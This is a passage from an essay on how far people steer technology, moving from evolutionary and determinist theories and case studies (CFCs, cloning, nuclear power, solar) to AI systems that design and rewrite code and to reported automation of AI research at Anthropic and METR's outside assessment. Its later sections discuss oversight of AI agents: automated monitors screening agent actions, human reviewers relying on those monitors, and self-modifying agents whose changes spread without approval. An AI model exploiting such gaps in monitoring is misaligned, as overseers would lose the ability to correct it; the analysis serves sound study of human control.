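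Lock-in also depends on increasing returns. If each adopter instead makes a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of further adoption level off. Arthur (1989) points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that buyers' expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to buy it early.

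The historical evidence that inferior technologies have won in this way is disputed. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. In support of steam, he cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam car could match a petrol car's weight and fuel cost. But what engineers could design in 1970 is weak evidence of what drivers could have bought in 1910, and Nelson reports the opposing view that steam and battery cars had major limitations then and still did in the 1990s. Arthur's other well-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considers inefficient for touch-typing. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a faster rival was poor. The model shows that an inferior technology can win, but not how often this happens.

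### Whether technological change is Darwinian

In standard biological theory, mutations do not arise because an organism needs them, and offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Technology differs on both counts. Cedar's engineers change the parts of the recipe they think cause the high cost, and if a change works, they can teach it to colleagues the next day. Nelson accepts that some economic models are therefore Lamarckian, after the discredited theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired. He still calls the process evolutionary because people trying to solve a problem cannot be sure which attempt will succeed.

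Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, argues that these differences rule out natural selection as an explanation of culture, in which she includes technology. Darwin had to explain how species accumulate change even though the changes an animal undergoes during its life disappear when it dies. An animal that loses its tail still has young with tails. He proposed that inherited traits slowly become more or less common over generations. Culture doesn't present the same problem, because acquired changes can be passed on. Once someone had thought of putting a handle on a cup, other cups could have handles too. People can also improve an idea many times before passing it on, and Gabora argues that these acquired changes swamp the slower effects of selection. She accepts that culture evolves, but through what she calls communal exchange. Life may have evolved by a similar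 process before organisms had a genetic code to copy.

The three cell makers illustrate swamping. Alder's growth and Cedar's decline lowered the average cost of a cell by about 6 cents. If Cedar's engineers then reduce their own cost from $10 to $9, the average falls by another 30 cents. In this example, learning within a firm lowers the average cost about five times as much as selection between firms. The numbers are invented, but economists could measure the same two effects in a real industry, so this part of the dispute need not depend on definitions alone.

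Defenders of selection can reply that it also works on variants that people design with a goal in mind. If Cedar's engineers test ten promising changes and keep one, they have selected among ten deliberate attempts. If all three firms try to make cheaper cells and only one succeeds, its growth still results from selection. Even in Gabora's own computer model, which she describes in *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024), agents can copy a neighbour's action if it is fitter than their own.

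Gabora's objection refutes the claim that technology evolves exactly as species do. She thinks natural selection requires a code that both builds an organism and is copied into its offspring, and batteries contain no such code. But her objection mostly doesn't apply to Winter and Nelson's model, which requires only that firms differ, that their results make some of them grow, and that their routines last.

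If learning matters more than selection, the direction of technology depends more on what people are trying to achieve, so they have more scope to control it. However, selection also affects their aims. Cedar's engineers, for example, are trying to cut costs because their firm is losing money.

### Selection by judgement, markets and war

In all these models, people can act at each of the six steps of innovation. They supply variation by setting goals and proposing designs, although AI systems can now also propose and judge designs. People select by testing designs, choosing one and deciding whether to adopt it. They retain a technology by building it into production lines, teaching it and copying it. Nelson notes that industries also form trade associations to lobby for favourable rules, and that whole sciences, such as metallurgy, have grown up to serve existing technologies. Both make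 a successful technology harder to displace.

When Cedar's head of research chooses a recipe, she selects it by judgement. Other people can ask her for reasons, show her new evidence and perhaps change her mind. In medicine and defence, Nelson considers professional judgement and political decisions about budgets more important than markets. A hospital committee that rejects a drug has deliberately influenced the direction of medicine.

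Markets select technologies without anyone directing the result, as with the bus makers' separate orders for batteries. War can do the same. If the army with longer-range missiles wins, other countries will copy its missiles, even if the officers on both sides would have preferred that neither had built them. Generals and customers use judgement, but each judges only a small part of what produces the outcome.

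Selection by markets or war also limits what people can choose by judgement. Suppose Cedar's cells cost $10 because its directors insist on an electrolyte that does not burn, and would cost $9 with the ordinary one. Buyers who compare only prices reduce Cedar's share of capacity from 33% to 30% in one round. The most obvious way for Cedar's engineers to save a dollar per cell is to go back to the flammable electrolyte. If they do, the industry's average cost falls by 30 cents and its measured productivity improves. The industry has then moved away from safer cells without anyone deciding that it should, even though people proposed, tested and chose every design.

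A legislature could change this result by banning flammable cells, which would give all three firms the same reason to use the safer electrolyte. Without such a law, the firms' freedom to choose it depends on how strongly they compete. If the safer electrolyte also adds a dollar to Alder's costs, Alder would still earn 50 cents per cell at a price of $9.50, but only 20 cents at $9.20. If the price falls below $9, its directors can keep making the safer cell only as long as someone is willing to cover the losses.

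## How far people steered technology before AI

People can lose control of innovation only to the extent that they had it. Evolutionary models give some reason to doubt how much they had, since competition can push firms towards a technology that none of their directors wanted. Technological determinists go further and claim that the course of technology hardly depends on human choices. If they are right, people would lose very little control over the direction of research by handing it over to AI systems.

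Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a recent version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor. They write that much the same technologies will arrive in much the same order whatever people choose now. They conclude that AI will eventually do nearly every human job.

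According to the essay, people have some control over the pace of technology, because they can hasten or delay it, but they don't control its direction. Pace and direction are hard to separate, though, because if people can delay one technology by thirty years and leave another alone, they can change the order in which the two arrive. Where early adoption leads to lock-in, that order may determine which one people end up using.

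People disagreed about how far they could steer technology long before AI. In 1954 the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", his word for the search for the most efficient method in every activity, had come to develop by its own logic. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a bridge or a power station can settle who has power over whom. If so, the public has reason to treat such designs as political decisions. But that makes sense only if engineers could have built something else.

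### Inventions that several people made at once

Barnett and colleagues assume that inventions appear soon after they become possible, no matter who makes them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes an older survey of parallel inventions between 1420 and 1901, according to which at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to railways.

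These cases are good evidence against control by individuals. If Bell had abandoned his work, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. They are weaker evidence about what a whole society can do. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and could expect to sell to the same kind of customer. A society that had directed its chemists and money elsewhere might have produced neither inventor.

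Inventions don't always appear soon after they become possible. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, and confirms that independent invention is common and that every technology builds on earlier ones. But glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, and the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. People had the glass, the sand and the need to tell the time for some 1,300 years before that. Lists of simultaneous inventions also omit things that people could have invented but never did, because such things leave no record.

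Barnett and colleagues' example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power to train it became available. In *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that people made the field ready for GPT-4 through choices that were not obviously profitable. Google published the design that language models use, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return.

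### Similar technologies in separate civilisations

The second premise is that societies with no contact develop the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, street grids, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

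Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. He answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. He adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

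His examples refute the claim that every society develops the same things in the same order. They don't refute the looser claim that societies end up with the same technologies in the long run, because Mexico has wheels today. Drago calls this looser claim unfalsifiable, since a determinist can always say that a missing technology will appear later. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks, because most early civilisations of Europe, Asia and North Africa could learn from one another, directly or through neighbours. The Americas therefore provide one of very few independent tests.

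How much convergence people find also depends on how closely they look. Printers in China used movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters while he needed a few dozen letters, and the invention spread much faster in Europe. The economist Matt Clancy takes a middle view in *Are technologies inevitable*. He argues that small changes in history could have produced very different technologies because so many combinations are possible. But he also gives reasons to expect less variation. Useful technologies may be a small part of what is possible, inventors may reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and they can survey the possibilities far better than biological evolution can.

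Accidents are another reason to doubt that the future is fixed. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A nuclear war that night would have greatly changed how technology developed. But this doesn't show that people steer technology, because if its development depends on luck, people still lack control even though the determinists are wrong.

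### Competition between those who adopt and those who abstain

Barnett and colleagues' third premise is the most important for control. The premise is that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, because anyone who abstains falls behind. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them.

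They argue that two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, don't show that people can resist a technology with large and immediate benefits. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams did the same job for about the same cost. Human cloning, they say, has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

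Drago objects that this narrows the thesis from a claim about technology in general to one about only those technologies that give a decisive advantage. Determinists can also easily protect the narrower thesis from evidence by deciding, once people have declined a technology, that it was never very advantageous. A fair test would estimate a technology's advantage without considering whether people adopted it.

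*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, puts the incentive for geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and records that large countries have so far held back. But a country that declines to cool the planet doesn't fall behind a neighbour that does, because both get the cooler climate. The case therefore shows people resisting a large incentive, but not a competitive one. We also can't tell how often restraint works from the case studies in Korzekwa (2023), *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, or from those of Barnett and colleagues, because AI Impacts chose its cases because somebody had held back, and Barnett and colleagues chose most of theirs because restraint had failed.

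The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the third premise. People failed to prevent the weapons from being built, but they did limit how many exist and where. Nine countries have them, and many others could have built them but did not. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Some critics also suspect the motive behind claims of inevitability. Scholars quoted in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* describe determinism as a popular myth that hides powerful interests. Drago notes that Mechanize is hiring, and that Marx, too, campaigned for a revolution he considered certain. But a company can profit from a true belief, so the argument for inevitability has to be judged on its premises.

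### Wide choice nearby, narrow choice over the long run

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. At small scales, engineers, firms and governments choose among many workable designs, and their interests and values explain their choices. Over long periods and across many countries, economic and military competition removes the choices that leave people poorer or weaker than their rivals. This is the same selection by markets and war that the evolutionary models describe, but it acts on whole societies.

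Japan fits both halves of the theory. From the 1630s its rulers kept most foreigners out, and for two centuries the country did without much of the technology that Europe was developing. American steamships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways and a modern navy.

In Dafoe's view, how far people can steer technology depends on how hard they have to compete, which can change. States now have treaties, inspectors and satellites that no government had in 1800. If their capacity to coordinate keeps growing, they may be able to refuse technologies that rival states could not refuse in the past. Barnett and colleagues treat this capacity as roughly fixed. Their critics' position depends on it growing faster than the advantages that new technologies offer, which is not guaranteed.

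### Collingridge's dilemma and its exceptions

Even where competition leaves people a choice, they still face Collingridge's dilemma, which is that they know too little about a technology's harms early on and controlling it later is costly. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he preferred decisions that people could later reverse or correct. Genus and Stirling apply this to scale, arguing that many small units of production leave more options open than a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. For example, a country loses much less by abandoning a solar farm than by abandoning a nuclear reactor.

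*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against about forty years of regulation. The article separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it and finds that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage. They tend to act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they catch up eventually.

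People have strong control over some other risks that they understand poorly. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes between organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread. Researchers paused the experiments, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The feared disaster never happened, though according to the article this may have been luck. Such pauses are possible because scientists in a field know one another and public agencies pay for much of their work.

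Risks have been hardest to manage when they worked through a mechanism nobody knew about. Regulators also struggle with technologies that have many uses, because the harm depends on what later users do. The article includes AI among the technologies defined so loosely that rules may easily miss their target.

### Four cases

The four technologies below are common examples in this debate. "Place" means where people develop or use a technology.

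| Technology | Main events | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: chemists warn of the danger. 1987: governments agree the Montreal Protocol. 1996: rich countries end most production of the main gases. 2010: the other countries follow | Direction, worldwide |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1996: Dolly the sheep is born. 1998: European states open a treaty against cloning humans. 2005: the UN adopts a non-binding declaration | Direction so far, though perhaps only pace |
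| Nuclear power | 1974: France begins a large building programme. 1979: a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melts down. 2023: Germany closes its last reactors | Pace and place |
| Solar cells | 1954: Bell Labs shows a practical silicon cell. 1994: Japan subsidises rooftop panels. 2000: Germany guarantees prices for solar power | Pace, and partly direction |

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had cooled refrigerators since the 1930s when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The industry was entrenched by the time this mechanism was discovered, so Collingridge's dilemma predicts that control would be slow and costly. Control was slow but it worked, partly because manufacturers could switch to other gases and keep making refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that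 stayed out, which put those countries at a competitive disadvantage, and every UN member eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that someone was making one of the banned gases again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell.

Firms had little reason to perfect substitutes for CFCs until governments threatened to restrict CFCs. This is a reply to determinists who point out that CFCs, like nuclear power, had substitutes. Governments changed the direction of the technology without foreseeing all the effects. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

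Cloning is weaker evidence that people can steer technology than it first appears. Many countries forbid human cloning, and thirty years after Dolly the sheep was born, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. But the bans have hardly been tested. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and scientists did not report monkeys cloned by the same method until 2018. Few people want a cloned child, and a state that hoped to copy its best scientists would have to wait decades for the copies to grow up. The bans also stopped only one use of the technique, since breeders went on cloning animals. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, researchers easily avoided clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell work.

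Countries steered nuclear power in different directions. France eventually got about 70% of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, utilities did not start building any new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. Protest and regulation were partly responsible, but rising costs and slower growth in demand had already led to cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident. Americans slowed nuclear power but did not abolish it, and other countries kept building reactors.

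The nuclear case also shows that people can control a technology and use that control badly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that Chernobyl, by far the deadliest reactor accident, will eventually cause about 4,000 premature deaths from cancer, in addition to about 35 deaths soon after the accident. It also estimates that pollution from American coal plants caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. By these estimates, a country that burned coal instead of using nuclear power probably chose the more dangerous option.

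Solar power is Drago's main example of steering. The first cells were far too expensive for ordinary use, and satellites were among their few uses. Governments then paid people to buy panels before the panels were competitive. This works when manufacturers learn from experience, because early purchases then make panels cheaper for later buyers. Historically, the price of solar panels has fallen by close to 20% each time total production doubled. At a rate of 20%, ten doublings reduce the price to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level. The price fell by more than 99% between the mid-1970s and 2019.

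This is a serious problem for the third premise. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a good substitute as a fact that decides whether people can refuse a technology, but people spent decades making solar power a good substitute. Cheap panels might have arrived without subsidies, but probably much later, because firms that expected losses would have made fewer panels.

Drago overstates the result, though, by putting renewable energy at close to half of electricity production. That figure is closer to its share of generating capacity. In 2024 renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity, much of it from old hydroelectric dams, and fossil fuel use was still rising. No government controlled the whole process, either. German households paid for many of the early solar panels, and Chinese companies ended up with most of the factories.

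### The control that people had

Before AI, individual inventors and firms could rarely decide whether a technology would exist. Governments could often speed up or delay a technology by years or decades, at least in their own countries. They could sometimes change its direction worldwide, when an alternative technology did the same job or when they were willing to fund an alternative until it could. None of these cases shows people permanently giving up a technology that offered a quick and decisive advantage over rivals. The nearest case is nuclear weapons, where people limited the number of weapons and their spread to more countries.

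This baseline is well above what Barnett and colleagues allow, but it is uncertain because four famous cases are weak evidence about all the technologies that nobody tried to steer. Steering also depended on having time. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, and another nine before rich countries ended most production. Solar cells took about sixty years to compete with fossil fuels on price. The biologists were much quicker. They called for a pause in 1974, and the main American funding agency issued safety rules in 1976. But only a few laboratories could do their experiments, and no company was yet selling the results.

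## AI systems that design: which steps people still take

The chemists who replaced CFCs and the engineers who improved solar cells had to think of each new design and test it themselves. In some fields, AI systems can now do both thousands of times without waiting for a person. People still decide what the work is for and whether to use the result. Software shows most clearly how much control this leaves them, because a computer can test a program within seconds.

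### How a design loop works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues describe it in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, the test that determines which variants to keep. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the marked parts.

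Google used it to improve how its data centres assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, but no further job can use them. The program to be improved was a short formula that rates how well a waiting job fits each machine. Its evaluator simulates a data centre using records of past workloads and measures how much capacity goes to waste. One round works as follows:

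1. **Seeding.** The system takes a few earlier formulas from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. **Proposing.** The language model writes a changed formula.
3. **Testing.** The evaluator runs the new formula and scores it.
4. **Keeping.** Promising formulas go into the database. High scorers seed later rounds more often, but the system also keeps some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

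AlphaEvolve can save computing time by giving each candidate an easy test first and fully testing only those that pass. If a full test takes an hour, the easy one takes a minute, and 90% of candidates fail the easy one, then testing a thousand candidates takes about 117 hours of computing instead of 1,000.

Google reports that the winning formula recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average, and that another of AlphaEvolve's programs cut the training time of Gemini, the company's language model, by 1%. Outsiders can check the mathematical results. Multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications with the textbook method and 49 with a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases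 and beat it in about a fifth.

Google's engineers kept the first and last of the six steps, setting the goal and deciding whether to use the formula. The system proposed and tested the candidates, and discarded most of them before anyone saw them. But the engineers wrote the evaluator, which determines the direction of the search. In the evolutionary model, buyers selected among the three battery makers, and no firm could change what buyers wanted. With AlphaEvolve, a single team defines what counts as better, so that team has more control over direction than any of those firms, provided that the score measures what the team wants.

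The engineers also got a formula they could read, which Novikov and colleagues give as one reason for preferring it to a neural network trained for the same job. Engineers who can read a formula have a better chance of predicting what it will do before they use it to run a data centre.

The method works only where a computer can score the candidates. A battery firm could use it to find a better charging schedule in simulation. Each round of testing a new electrolyte would still take months of charging and draining real cells, even if machines ran the laboratory.

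### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that lets the model do things such as open files and run programs. A design loop can try to improve that code. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was useful. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, tests each change instead.

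The system starts with one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model examines a record of the agent's work and suggests a new feature, and the agent edits its own code to add it. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% of those in another benchmark, Polyglot, up from 14.2%. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task before picking the best. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains came from making better use of it.

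AIDE² also applies a design loop to an agent's own code. It is named after AIDE, which drafts, debugs and revises machine-learning programs, scoring each version to find better ones. People still set the goal in such a system, because someone has to choose the tasks and how to score the results.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the benchmark, confined the agents to a closed computing environment and wrote the rule for picking agents, which the agents could not change. But once a new agent joined the archive, the system could pick it to produce the next one without anyone's approval. With AlphaEvolve, the new formula had to go through an engineer before it reached the data centre. In a self-modifying loop, a bad change can pass to later agents before anyone has seen it. People can stop the run, but the only adoption decision they keep is whether to use the finished agent.

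### What AI companies report about themselves

Developing a new language model is much less orderly than either loop. It involves hundreds of people, many half-formed ideas and training runs too expensive to repeat thousands of times. The companies that develop these models have published figures on how much of the work their models now do.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, who checked it, or how much human work Claude replaced. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds four times as much, Claude's share is 80% even though it has replaced none of their work.

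Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring what people still do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index as a scale from level 0, where AI takes no part, to level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no measured area had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

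People may review very little of this work. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent takes it. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and passes about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers, or about one for every four or five million decisions.

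Human oversight isn't limited to those 50 cases, because researchers also see what the agents produce when they use it. But the reviewers rely on the monitors to flag cases, so if the monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers probably won't find out about it.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

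The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and their interests could bias the figures in either direction. A company raising money benefits from seeming far ahead, while one that has promised extra precautions once its research reaches a certain speed benefits from finding that it hasn't reached that speed yet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

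METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and records of how much code each team produced. They also conducted about 15 interviews, according to the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic turned down a few of their data requests.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR finds that Anthropic's models have gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the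 index is a fair measure, the pace has almost certainly risen but may not have doubled.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three, whose training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. On the public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anyone outside the company who tried to measure the pace of its research would therefore have seen less of the acceleration, and seen it later.

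### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic was using more each year, but it had also done so before the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, though it is very uncertain about that number. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

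If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Most of the increase would then depend on machines doing work that people used to do, or that nobody had time for.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working on its own, although there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. METR's finding supports the claim that the process still needs human researchers, but not The Indian Express's inference that they remain in control of it. A researcher who does two weeks' work in one with AI's help has not decided that the company should move twice as fast, and may not be able to slow it down.

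The researchers report far larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity does not raise the whole company's by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes a program in an hour instead of twelve may still have to wait a week for the training run. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

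METR's own estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, while real research includes many whose answers are not. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

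Outsiders cannot settle these points because they haven't seen most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

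The reason is fair, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be very useful to a rival. But the public then has an estimate of the pace and very little means of checking what causes it. The 80% figure matters most for human control, and people outside the two organisations have to take it largely on trust.

### Learning about the acceleration in time

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater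 acceleration.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. By November, Cotra thought they had, as she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had seen only the public version of the report.

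On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In documentation dated 9 November, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, but it had not been published by 12 November.

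To control a development, people must first learn of it in time, and Anthropic has admitted failing to do so. Zinner compared successive versions of the company's filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Test scores necessarily arrive late because researchers must do the work and train the model before anyone can score it.

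Acting on expectations, as Anthropic did in November, gives people an earlier warning, but the warning is harder to check. An outside evaluator can recalculate a trend in test scores, but Anthropic has not published its forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### Research that its original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do research from start to finish, which faster progress on well-specified tasks does not show. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers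 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

The result comes from only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please, though they also know best where an answer is likely to go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Agents can carry out a project once someone has defined it, but people are still better at judging whether the outcome is worthwhile.

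Experts disagree about how long that will last. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and published the findings as *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. Some participants expected automated research to build on itself and accelerate sharply, while others expected it to stall on the tasks that machines do badly. Their assumptions about how research works differed so much that new data might not resolve the disagreement. For example, the first group can interpret METR's doubling as the start of a runaway process, while the second can interpret it as a one-time gain from automating the easy parts.

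### The six steps in AI research and in drug design

Machines have taken over fewer steps in fields where a computer cannot run the decisive test. Insilico Medicine used AI systems to pick a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to generate molecules that would block that protein. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them. In a trial that Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the resulting drug, rentosertib, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. The trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

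A faster computer would not have shortened those 12 weeks. During a drug trial, doctors can report harm, patients can drop out and regulators can refuse to allow the next stage. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research without asking anyone outside the company, and Anthropic's staff used one this way before the public had heard of it.

| Step | AI research, late 2026 | Drug design, as with rentosertib |
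|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People set priorities and budgets | People choose the disease, and AI helps to pick the target protein |
| Proposing designs | People and AI together, with AI writing most of the code at Anthropic | AI generates molecules, and chemists decide which to make |
| Testing | Computers run most tests, and people judge results that no score can settle | Chemists, doctors and patients |
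| Choosing | AI selects among variants inside a design loop, and people choose which projects and models go ahead | The company's scientists and managers |
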